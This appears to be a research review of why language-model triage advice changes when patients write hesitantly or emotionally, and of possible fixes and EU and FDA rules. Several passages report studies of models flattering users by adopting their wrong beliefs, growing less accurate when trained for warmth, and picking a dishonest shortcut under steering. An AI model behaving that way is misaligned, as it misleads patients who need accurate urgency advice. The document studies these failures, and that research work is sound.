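The best-supported explanation is that changes on individual questions cancel out in the average. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions 100 times each, beginning with either "Please" or "I order you to". Average accuracy was about the same, but the success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question and 63 points higher with the other wording on another. These are the most extreme of the 198 questions, but chance differences between independent runs would rarely exceed 20 points.

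The follow-up by Kumar and Dobariya contains a similar case. With the rude prompt, Flash Lite missed 25 questions it had got right with the neutral one, but its total fell by only 17 out of 570, so about 8 other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Its scores were identical in all ten runs, so randomness is an unlikely cause. Zhao and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results could also include changes that cancel out. They could count those changes from the answers they already have.

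Another difference is that benchmark experiments usually add a separate sentence, while the triage experiments reword the message itself. Zhao and colleagues tried both on the arithmetic problems. Averaged over four models and six emotions, a separate sentence before the question lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point, and an emotional paraphrase of the question lowered it by 3.4 points. This supports the idea that the difference in method matters, but it doesn't show that emotion caused the larger drop, because the experiment had no neutral paraphrase for comparison. All four models did worst on the "surprise" paraphrases, losing 6.6 to 7.8 points, which suggests that some of those paraphrases garbled the problem.

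The form of the edit may also explain why two medical results conflict. Emotional sentences barely affected accuracy on exam questions here, but *The Medium is the Message* found that exclamation marks inside exam-style cases lowered it by 5 to 8 points. Both kinds of question have a correct answer, so wording can affect accuracy even on questions that have one. The models could also explain the conflict, since the earlier experiment used older ones.

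Still, emotional wording should change answers less often when a question has a clear answer than when the decision is close. Suppose an emotional sentence lowers the log-odds of an answer by 0.5. An answer the model would otherwise give 98% of the time falls to about 97%, while one it would give 50% of the time falls to 38%. Whether a patient needs to be seen today is often a close decision, but few arithmetic problems are. In the ChatGPT Health test, a relative's dismissive remark had a significant effect only in borderline cases, which fits this account, although the remark was an opinion, not a change of style.

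Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the idea more directly. They had every model judge each of 200 unedited posts 15 times to see how undecided it was, then checked how often the edits changed its verdict. Verdicts changed about twice as often on posts where the models were more undecided. The predicted rates were 35% to 55% for those posts and 15% to 25% for posts on which the models were nearly unanimous.

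But when a model is uncertain, its verdict can also change between runs on the same unedited post. At the higher level of uncertainty, two runs would disagree roughly 35% to 45% of the time, so randomness could account for most of those changes. At the lower level, they would disagree only about 3% of the time, so the edits had a clearer effect on posts where the model had seemed certain. The threshold explanation could still be right, because counting changed verdicts can miss a real shift when a model is uncertain. Also running each edited post many times would show whether the edits shift the probabilities more in close cases.

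None of these experiments tested whether it matters what the emotion is about. The sentences in the benchmark experiment mostly express a feeling about the task or the assistant, which has no bearing on the answer. A patient's fear is usually about the symptom, so it may be relevant. If a model's answers changed somewhat with relevant feelings but not with irrelevant ones, they would be stable on benchmarks and vary more in triage, and both results would be reasonable. Researchers could check this by placing either "I'm terrified of this pain" or "I'm terrified of my driving test" before the same description of chest pain.

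## Causes of the sensitivity and attempts to reduce it

A model could be sensitive to wording because of patterns in the text it learned from, or because people rewarded agreeable answers during its training. The model may also guess from the wording who is writing, or the decision may be so close that any edit could reverse it. These causes can act together. For example, when a decision is close, a slight effect from one of the other causes may be enough to change the answer.

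If answers change only because decisions are close, the advice should shift towards more care about as often as towards less, unless the model already gives nearly everyone the same advice. The "colorful" rewrites of patients' messages roughly fit this pattern, with increases and reductions in self-management advice almost cancelling out. Stigmatising phrases in clinicians' notes shifted all nine models' recommendations towards less treatment, which close decisions alone don't explain.

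### Patterns in the training text

If doctors in the training text respond less urgently to hesitant patients, a model that imitates the text may do the same. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the finding that physicians treat patients less aggressively after reading stigmatising notes about them. A direct test would change the training text and check whether the model's sensitivity to wording changes too.

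*RetiJev* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on a small model for grading eye disease. One version learned from notes in a standard wording, and another also saw one paraphrase of each training case. These are the percentages of correct answers on new cases:

| Test notes | Trained on standard wording | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Paraphrased by the model that wrote the training notes | 83.0 | 99.5 |
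| Paraphrased by a different model | 78.1 | 97.4 |

A larger model with no training on the task scored between 83% and 87% on all three sets, so the paraphrases were not inherently much harder. The small model had learned to rely on familiar wording, and varied examples largely corrected this. But the paraphrases weren't designed to sound hesitant or alarmed, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to associate "maybe" with mild illness.

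### Approval and warmth

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer comforting answers to correct ones, a model may learn to put a worried user's feelings ahead of the facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest this as one explanation for their results, and the tension between warmth and honesty in human conversation as another. They tested what happens when a model learns to sound warm, but they didn't test either explanation directly.

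They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer without changing its content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to write the warmer replies. Before and after this training, the models answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions came with a statement of the user's feelings, a wrong belief, or both. The table shows how much the training raised the error rate:

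| Message | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With happiness, sadness or anger | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from separate statistical models, and in one of them the increase for the question alone is 6.8 points. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points, and medicine had the highest.

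The warm models performed worse than the originals, and sadness widened that gap by about 4.5 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. This shows that training for warmth can make a model more sensitive to sadness. It doesn't show how much sadness affects an ordinary chatbot, because the figure only compares the warm models with the originals.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so training on rewritten replies does not generally cause the loss of accuracy. Simply instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently.

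An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that the researchers instructed GPT-4o to write in a warm style, which included "sincere reassurance" and validation of the user's feelings, while preserving the facts. They checked a sample of 50 replies. If any of the others softened a warning, the models trained on them would have learned to soften warnings too.

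### Guesses about the writer

A model may infer the writer's gender, age or background from hedges or emotional wording and adjust its advice accordingly. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations containing indirect demographic cues with matched neutral ones. In five models, they found a pattern of internal activity that correlated with changes in the recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the pattern for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

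*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports a less successful attempt, which shifted models' internal representations of the user towards "no information" about their group. For questions that tested the stereotype indirectly, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The two results suggest that a model's guess about the user can affect its advice, but that erasing the guess is unreliable.

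Neither experiment shows that hedging triggers such a guess, and the experiments on patients' messages did not report whether it does.

### Inside a triage decision

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined three open-weight models as they read the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health replication. The models answered the same cases either by choosing a letter or by writing free text. The researchers wanted to know whether asking for a letter changed how a model processed the patient's story, or only how it turned that story into an answer.

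Researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. A few features that respond to medical text became active on the patient's story in both formats. A simple classifier could also predict from the model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. Given one case where it was acceptable and one where it wasn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 95% to 100% of the time, with no significant difference between formats.

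Just before the model produced an answer letter, the medical features were inactive and the urgency of the case was harder to detect. In two of the models, features associated with the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured direct influence on the letter. This suggests that the problem arises when the model selects an answer rather than when it reads the story.

The finding is easy to overstate. For most of the medical analysis, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used three features per layer, chosen because they respond to medical text, so it isn't surprising that these features are inactive on a formatting instruction. An inactive feature always has a measured direct influence of zero, but the information it carried may already have moved into other features. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other clinical representations.

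The study also provides some evidence that answers are unstable near a decision threshold. When the two formats led to different recommendations, the recommendations were usually only one level of urgency apart. In the smallest model, a classifier could predict from the model's internal activity in one format which cases would switch between right and wrong in another. Moving the formatting instructions to the start of the prompt substantially changed this signal, so it may not be a general sign of a close decision.

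All of this concerns the answer format. Researchers could study tone by running the same analysis on plain and hedged versions of a message. If the urgency were equally readable from both, the hedge would probably be affecting the choice of answer. If it were less readable from the hedged version, the hedge would be changing how the model interprets the symptoms.

### How models represent emotion

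In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, then averaged its internal activity over each emotion's stories. The resulting patterns also appeared when the model processed other passages where the emotion was relevant.

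A model's internal emotion patterns can reflect the situation as well as the user's tone. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" pattern became stronger in the model's later layers, although the user still said they felt great. In another prompt, a user had had sharp chest pains for weeks but was "sure it's nothing to worry about", and Claude's reply began by contradicting this.

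Claude had separate representations for the emotion of whoever was speaking and that of the other person in the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues then strengthened or weakened some of the emotion representations, a technique called steering. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic. Weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

Steering could also change how urgently the model recommended care. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely questioned the belief and suggested that the user "maybe talk to someone about the anxiety". Weakening "calm" made it tell the user to see a psychiatrist immediately, and strengthening "loving" made it encourage the belief. This is only one example, but it shows that a reply's advice can change along with its emotional style. It fits the results of warmth training,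 which used different models and a different method.

The steered patterns mainly represent the current speaker's emotion, and during a reply that speaker is the chatbot. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if researchers changed the model's representation of the *user's* fear but left the message unchanged. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also found emotion patterns that were consistent across layers and languages, and used them to change the emotional tone of text, which is different from changing a triage decision.

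The evidence from smaller models is weaker. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, tested 653 groups of matched messages under six framings, such as a request for documentation or for help understanding something. Classifiers could predict from the models' internal activity whether a reply would read a lot into the user's state, even for a framing left out of their training, with balanced accuracy of about 72% to 83%. But the words of the prompt alone explained much of this. Steering the models with a pattern taken from differences between restrained and more interpretive replies partly changed their replies. This shows that researchers can steer the style of a reply, but not that framing works through the same pattern.

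Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, steered two very small models with a "pressure" pattern. The steering made the larger model more likely to choose a dishonest shortcut and the smaller one less likely. Both results are weak evidence because the test used only four prompts.

### How models represent the user's opinion

The evidence is better for opinions. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They copied internal activity from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the correct answer.

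In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the result around layer 12, before the model began retrieving its answer at layer 17. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

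The same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter, and when the user suggested it after the model had already answered. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative, different heads were involved, and they suppressed the original answer. These tests varied the form of the opinion but not how certain the user sounded, so they don't explain why "I'm certain" persuades models more than "maybe".

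Accuracy on questions where the user gives no opinion also can't show what disabling the heads loses when the user is right. If the heads carry whatever answer the user suggests, disabling them would presumably discard correct suggestions too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar problem with steering. Its steering pattern overlapped almost equally with the activity behind sycophantic agreement and the activity behind agreement with facts.

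Models that reason before answering may need a different approach. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), classifiers using the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt did little better than chance at predicting whether it would agree with the user. Their accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points during the reasoning. Some of the agreement therefore seems to develop after the model has processed the user's opinion.

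### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer an altered prompt as it would answer the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against wrong suggestions from users:

1. They gave the model a plain question and recorded its answer.
2. They added a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A was wrong.
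3. They trained the model to give its recorded answer to the question with the cue.

If $y$ is the model's answer to the plain prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the altered versions of that prompt, the training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(y \mid x_j)$$

as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation. Here $P(y \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to the altered prompt $x_j$, so the loss falls as the plain answer becomes more likely for the altered prompts.

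Irpan and colleagues also tried a version that matches the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It penalises the squared difference between the model's activity on the two prompts, measured over their shared ending. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on answers from an older, weaker model generally gave worse results, which supports having the model supply its own answers.

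The procedure would be easy to adapt to patients' messages by pairing plain versions with versions that express doubt or fear, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. The eye-disease model is the nearest medical example, but it was trained on correct labels, whereas consistency training teaches a model to reproduce its own answers, including its mistakes.

In the invented example of 200 patients, hedging made 13 right answers wrong and 13 wrong answers right. Perfect consistency training would undo both changes, leaving accuracy at 80%. The training would still be worthwhile, because four fewer people who need a doctor would be told to stay at home. But if the model tells the man with chest pain to wait when he writes plainly, training would teach it to tell him the same when he is frightened. Research cited in the rate-matching paper found that consistency training can make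 existing misalignment worse.

The training also teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between the two prompts. That is appropriate when the difference is "sorry to bother you" but dangerous when it is "she's sort of breathing". *BASIL* (2025) similarly argues that a user's stated belief can count as evidence. Someone with medical knowledge would therefore have to choose the training pairs, since badly chosen pairs could make the model very consistent but less safe.

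### Rewriting messages into neutral language

Developers could have a chatbot rewrite each message in neutral language before answering, instead of retraining the model. Nobody appears to have tested this on patients' hedged or emotional messages. In the experiment on stigmatising notes, neutral rewriting helped less than extra reasoning did.

An experiment by Irpan and colleagues gives some idea of what a perfect rewrite could achieve. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question containing a wrong suggestion, they replaced its internal activity with the activity from the plain question. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activity at only one layer raised it to 65%. A working chatbot would have no plain version to copy from, so it would have to identify what to remove.

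The main drawback of removing hedges and emotional wording from prompts is lost information. The mild tone rewrites by Gourabathina and colleagues changed the physicians' majority recommendation in 9% to 26% of cases, though ordinary disagreement among physicians probably explains much of that. Real patients' hedges may carry more information.

The rewriter can also make mistakes, as when patient-style rewrites of the ChatGPT Health vignettes softened the signs of urgency. A more cautious rewriter would delete apologies and remarks like "I was just wondering" but keep every hedge attached to a symptom. Although it would remove less of the tone's influence, it would be less likely to turn "sort of breathing" into "breathing".

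Telling the model to ignore the writer's tone would be easier, but it may not be enough. In the experiment on demographic cues, removing the internal signal often worked better than an instruction.

### Asking follow-up questions

The answer to a question such as "Does the pain stop you from climbing the stairs?" could replace a vague hedge with a fact. It could also reveal symptoms that the patient left out of their first message, as people often do. Asking helps only if the model uses the answers well.

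In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, and 50 written by clinicians. The models assigned one of five levels of urgency after the first four turns and at four later points. Their accuracy did not improve significantly between the first point and the end of the conversation. Removing the opening turns changed their decisions throughout, while removing later ones made almost no difference.

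The models could identify warning signs in the later turns, but they didn't use them well. In the four open-weight models, the average log-probability of the correct level fell by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first point and the last, equivalent to its probability falling to between 48% and 16% of its initial value.

In another test on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three clinicians could choose when to decide. The clinicians tended to wait longer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct levels and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30.

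This is discouraging, but the nurse asked the questions, so the test doesn't show how well models would choose their own questions. The models also had to give a single label, a format that can distort triage results. And the researchers did not compare patients who hedged with patients who spoke plainly. A better test would let a chatbot question both groups and measure whether its advice to them became more similar.

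Follow-up questions also take time, and some patients won't reply. If the first message describes an emergency, the chatbot should tell the patient to get help before asking anything else.

### Comparing several rewordings

A chatbot could also answer several versions of the message and pass the case to a clinician if the recommendations differ. No one seems to have tested this directly for tone. Srirag and colleagues took the majority of five answers to the same prompt, which did not improve their results overall. However, a majority vote discards disagreement between answers instead of using it as a warning, as the chatbot would here.

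In the invented example, the plain and hedged versions lead to different advice for 26 of the 200 patients. Because the decision is yes or no, one of the two answers is wrong in each case. If a clinician reviewed these 26 patients (13%) and resolved every case correctly, accuracy would rise from 80% to 86.5%. The other 27 errors would go unnoticed because both versions give the same wrong answer.

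If no clinician is available, the chatbot could follow the more urgent recommendation. Compared with answering only the hedged message, this would send 17 more people to a doctor, 10 of whom need to go. That is reasonable if under-triage is the worse error. Adding more versions of the message would catch more unstable answers, but would also cause more unnecessary visits and require more computation.

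Even if a model gave the same advice for every wording of a message, that advice could still be unsafe. In the nurse–patient conversations, the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct level of urgency. One model's answers to different wordings could easily share errors in the same way.

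## Whether it should be treated as a safety concern

Researchers have yet to show that any remedy works on patients' hedged or frightened messages. In the meantime, developers and regulators have to decide how serious the problem is. The argument for treating it as a safety concern has five premises:

1. A model's advice changes when only the style of a message changes.
2. The facts of the case don't justify the change.
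3. Some of the changes harm patients.
4. The harm falls more heavily on people who write in certain ways.
5. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem.

If hedging or emotional wording changes a model's answers without justification and those changes harm patients, this sensitivity is dangerous regardless of which patients are harmed. If it harms some patients more than others, it is also unfair. Accuracy tests can miss the problem, which would explain how a developer could release an affected model without noticing.

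### Whether style changes the advice

There is strong evidence that rewording a message changes a model's advice more often than sending the same message twice. The evidence that hedges or emotional wording change advice more often than other edits do is much weaker, since typing errors and neutral paraphrases often changed about as many answers.

This gap matters more for fairness than for danger. If every rewording were equally likely to make a patient miss out on a referral, the advice would be arbitrary, but hesitant writers would fare no worse than anyone else.

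On arithmetic and medical exam questions, an emotional sentence usually changed accuracy by one or two percentage points at most. Effects this small are less reassuring for triage than for help with algebra, because more triage decisions are close and a steady average can hide changes for individual patients.

The age of the evidence is a bigger weakness. The most detailed experiments on patients' messages used GPT-4, GPT-4o and models of similar age. Results from newer models are mixed. Nine of them all chose less treatment after reading stigmatising notes, but a patient's stated fear barely changed GPT-5.4's advice on aneurysms. The old rates therefore don't justify condemning a current chatbot, but a developer can't assume that a new model is free of the problem, and a reassuring result will go out of date just as quickly. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard informatics researcher quoted by Mount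 Sinai, concluded that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional."

### Whether the facts justify the change

Tone can be evidence about the patient, as when an emergency caller says "she's sort of breathing." A model that ignored every hedge would be worse than one that responded to some of them. But anyone defending the changes in general on this ground would have to show that style predicts how ill people are, and that the model adjusts its advice in the right direction and by about the right amount.

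The experiments give some reason to doubt this. Even on cases where the physicians' advice stayed the same, a change of tone made GPT-4o less accurate, though not MedGemma. But Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered texts in *The MedPerturb Dataset* may have hidden or played down clinical information. So the second premise holds for some models and some messages, but researchers can't yet say what share of all the changes in answers were unjustified.

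Hospitals could use their own records to check whether patients who hedge about chest pain have fewer heart attacks than patients who describe the same pain plainly. A slightly less urgent reply to patients who hedge might be correct if they have fewer, but not if they have just as many.

Doctors respond to tone too, but internists who discounted chest pain because the patient seemed "histrionic" are a poor standard for a model. Doctors' susceptibility is a stronger objection to the claim that chatbots make patients worse off, because a patient whose alternative is an equally susceptible doctor would face the same problem without the chatbot. Marzyeh Ghassemi, senior author on *The Medium is the Message*, told MIT News that models "are fragile to changes that human clinicians are not". The published comparisons support that for some models but not for all.

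### From changed advice to harm

None of the rewrite experiments followed real patients, so the evidence of harm is indirect. It consists of cases in which the model dropped a recommendation that clinicians thought the patient needed after the prompt was reworded. Some real patients would be harmed by following such advice, but the experiments can't show how many.

One objection is that clinicians may review the output. This is a fair point about hospital software, such as the GPT-4 tools that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has built for drafting messages to patients. A clinician who reads the patient's message alongside the draft can catch plainly wrong advice.

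Borderline advice is harder to catch. The clinician sees only one reply to one message, and can't see that the same patient would have got a referral by writing more plainly. If the software also decides which messages are urgent, a hedged message may wait for hours before anyone reads it. Overloaded clinicians may also rely on the draft. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary for clinicians, argues that software can gain authority over their decisions while they remain liable for them.

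Clinicians' organisations are reluctant to be the main safeguard. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have lobbied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for safety, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Clinician review also does not protect someone with chest pain who asks a chatbot at home.

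### An invented example

The expected number of people seriously harmed because of hedging can be written as

$$H = N \times h \times b \times r \times f \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages, $h$ is the share that are heavily hedged, and $b$ is the share of those hedged messages whose writers need to see a doctor. $r$ is the excess share of needed recommendations that hedging removes. $f$ is the share of patients who lose a recommendation, follow the advice and stay at home, and $d$ is the share of those staying at home whom the delay seriously harms.

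All the values in this table are invented, although the range for $r$ is based on published results:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that are heavily hedged ($h$) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Their writers who need a visit ($b$) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Needed recommendations lost to hedging ($r$) | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Patients who follow the advice ($f$) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
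| Those seriously harmed by the delay ($d$) | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| **Recommendations wrongly lost per 100,000 messages** | 10 | 150 | 800 |
| **People seriously harmed per 100,000 messages** | 0.05 | 7.5 | 128 |

In the middle column, 30,000 of the 100,000 messages are hedged, and 6,000 of the people who wrote them need a visit. Hedging removes the recommendation for 150 of these people. Half of those 150 stay at home, and the delay seriously harms 7 or 8 of them.

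The value of $r$ has to be derived from the published error rate. Gourabathina and colleagues report an error rate for visits of 1.95 points under hedging, give or take 1.35, as a share of all messages with a clinician's verdict. If 80% of those patients needed a visit, about 2.5% of the patients who needed one wrongly lost the recommendation, with a range of roughly 0.8% to 4.1%. Applying the published 2% directly to the 30,000 hedged messages would give 600 lost recommendations instead of 150, because it assumes that people who write to a chatbot need a doctor as often as the patients in the test set.

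The result in the high column is 2,560 times the result in the low one. The rewrite experiments measure only $r$, which accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 640 comes from uncertainty about how people write, how ill they are, whether they follow the chatbot's advice and how much a delay matters. Another rewrite experiment would therefore narrow the estimate only a little. Following up a few thousand people who had asked a chatbot about a symptom would narrow it much more.

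A rough check suggests that the higher values can't all be right. If each of ChatGPT Health's roughly 40 million daily users sent one message, the high column would mean more than 50,000 people seriously harmed every day, and the middle column would mean 3,000. Hospitals would presumably have noticed either number. Many health questions are requests for general information, so the true values of $b$ and $d$ are probably nearer the low column, which would mean 20 people seriously harmed a day, or about 7,300 a year. Harm on that scale, spread across many countries and illnesses, would be almost impossible to see in health statistics.

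### Whether the errors cancel out

The example counts only lost recommendations, but hedging can also produce needed ones. This is the strongest reason to think the harm is smaller than the error rate suggests.

But a good model misses few recommendations, so hedging has few to restore. Suppose the model would recommend a visit to 5,400 of the 6,000 patients if they wrote plainly, and miss the other 600. If hedging removes 150 of the 5,400 recommendations, or 2.8%, it would have to restore 150 of the 600, or 25%, to make up for them. So the errors would cancel only if hedging were nine times as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. That could happen if hedging generally made the model more cautious, but not if it just changed answers at random.

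Unnecessary visits don't make up for missed ones either, since under-triage is normally the worse error. A fair assessment would count the two separately.

### Whether some writers suffer more

The evidence for uneven harm is suggestive at best. The difference between women and men in *The Medium is the Message* could be due to their different illnesses. The rewrites only imitated the writing of vulnerable groups, so the experiment doesn't show that real members of those groups write that way or get worse advice.

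There is also some evidence against the premise. If the slight net fall in self-management advice under hedging is real, hedging helps hesitant writers with one kind of advice but hurts them with another.

The people most affected by wording could also be the most likely to act on the advice. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that disadvantaged users are more likely to prompt errors and have a financial incentive to believe a chatbot that says nothing is wrong. They offer no measurements of either effect. If 80% of the patients in the middle column followed the advice instead of 50%, the number seriously harmed would rise from 7.5 to 12, an increase that an average over all users would miss.

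### What accuracy tests miss

Many medical tests of language models use tidy cases written by clinicians. Because these cases contain no hesitant or frightened messages, the tests miss the errors that such messages can cause.

Adding restyled messages to a test doesn't always solve the problem, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, as they did in *The Medium is the Message*. Most of the models in *Sense and Sensitivity* visibly lost accuracy, so such a test would catch some affected models, but counting lost recommendations would catch more.

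### A defect, an unfairness or a hazard

People who call this sensitivity a safety concern may mean that it makes models less reliable, that it is unfair, or that it is dangerous enough to block deployment. Each claim requires different evidence.

To show that a product has a reliability defect, a tester has to find that its advice changes more often when a prompt is reworded than when the same prompt is run again, in cases where clinicians agree that the facts have stayed the same. The older models had this defect. Testing a current chatbot for it would take little computing. Gourabathina and colleagues say that all the experiments in *The Medium is the Message* can be repeated in under eight days on three graphics processors.

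To show that a model treats patients unfairly, testers would need real messages from different groups of equally ill patients, and would have to find that one group gets worse advice because of how it writes. They would also have to show that a neutral paraphrase doesn't worsen the advice just as much. Nobody would need to have been seriously hurt, since it is unfair to refuse one of two equally ill patients an appointment for writing timidly. Existing studies make such unfairness plausible but don't establish it.

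Concluding that the hazard should block deployment requires an estimate of how likely serious harm is. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, accounts for both the probability and the severity of harm (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The rewrite experiments measure one part of the probability and provide little information about the severity.

The studies are also too small to rule out rare but serious failures. If a model keeps its recommendation in all $n$ independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. A perfect result on the 223 patient messages that physicians labelled in *Sense and Sensitivity* would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.3%. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergency referrals are lost would require testing about 3,000 different emergencies, with no referral lost in any of them.

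Testers would also have to compare the decisions patients make with the chatbot to those they would make without it. In the British trial, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one, so blocking the chatbots would not clearly have improved those decisions.

Errors also have sources other than wording. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 clinical cases in which models gave advice that could cause severe harm 8.9% to 24.5% of the time, depending on the model. These figures aren't comparable with the reduced-care error rate, but they suggest that a regulator worried about harm should look at the whole error rate and treat wording as one contributor.

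Whether the effect is a safety concern can depend on the product, even when the underlying model is the same. If software decides by itself who gets an appointment, a modest number of missed emergency referrals might justify keeping it off the market. The same defect could be acceptable in a drafting tool if a nurse checks every reply against the patient's message.

The answer also depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The missing evidence counts against makers if they must show that a product is safe before selling it, but it lets the product stay on sale if a regulator must show that it is dangerous.

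### The robustness duty in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. The article has no specific provision on tone or paraphrasing and sets no numerical limit. Still, it would be hard to call a triage tool consistent if it withdrew a referral because a patient wrote "sort of wondering".

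Whether the duty applies to a product depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. Software sold as a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, as EU law requires for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. A general chatbot that its provider doesn't offer for medical purposes will usually fall outside both categories, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The duty could therefore apply to a model in a hospital's triage software but not to the same model on the man's phone.

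The duty doesn't apply yet, even to the products it covers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The new date for medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. ICT&Health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that some other high-risk rules start in December 2027. These should cover emergency triage systems that aren't medical devices.

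The same law allows the European Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, for products whose own safety rules give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which systems and duties this affects. Until it does, makers of medical chatbots can't be sure how much of Article 15 will apply to them.

### The position in the United States

The FDA has no rule on robustness to wording, but it raised the idea in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which it published on 18 August 2026 and opened for comment until 19 October. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to the agency's page for it. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers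 and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The law firm Covington writes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could still take months or years.

The paper suggests ten areas for testing, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) sets out. Several bear on hedged and emotional messages:

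- Robustness tests would cover repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of information and long conversations.
- Subgroup tests would compare dialects, accents and levels of literacy as well as demographic groups.
- Safety tests would check whether the device resists giving too much reassurance, and whether it recommends too little or too much urgent care.

Tone isn't listed separately. The closest item, emotional manipulation, covers attempts to push a device outside its intended role, not patients who are simply frightened. A developer could also pass a paraphrase test based on average accuracy even if its device stopped recommending urgent care in some cases. To prevent this, the FDA could ask developers to combine the robustness and safety tests by counting how many urgent care recommendations disappear when the wording changes.

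The agency would expect more evidence for riskier functions. It would judge risk by how strongly the software directs an action and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer are. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though it is only information. Functions for patients may rank higher still, because patients can't easily check the answer. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking.

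The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For this problem, that would be a poor trade unless the maker's monitoring included rewriting real messages in other styles, resending them and comparing the answers. Clinicians who review a sample of real conversations may spot a missed emergency, but they can't tell whether the wording caused it, because each patient sent only one version of the message.

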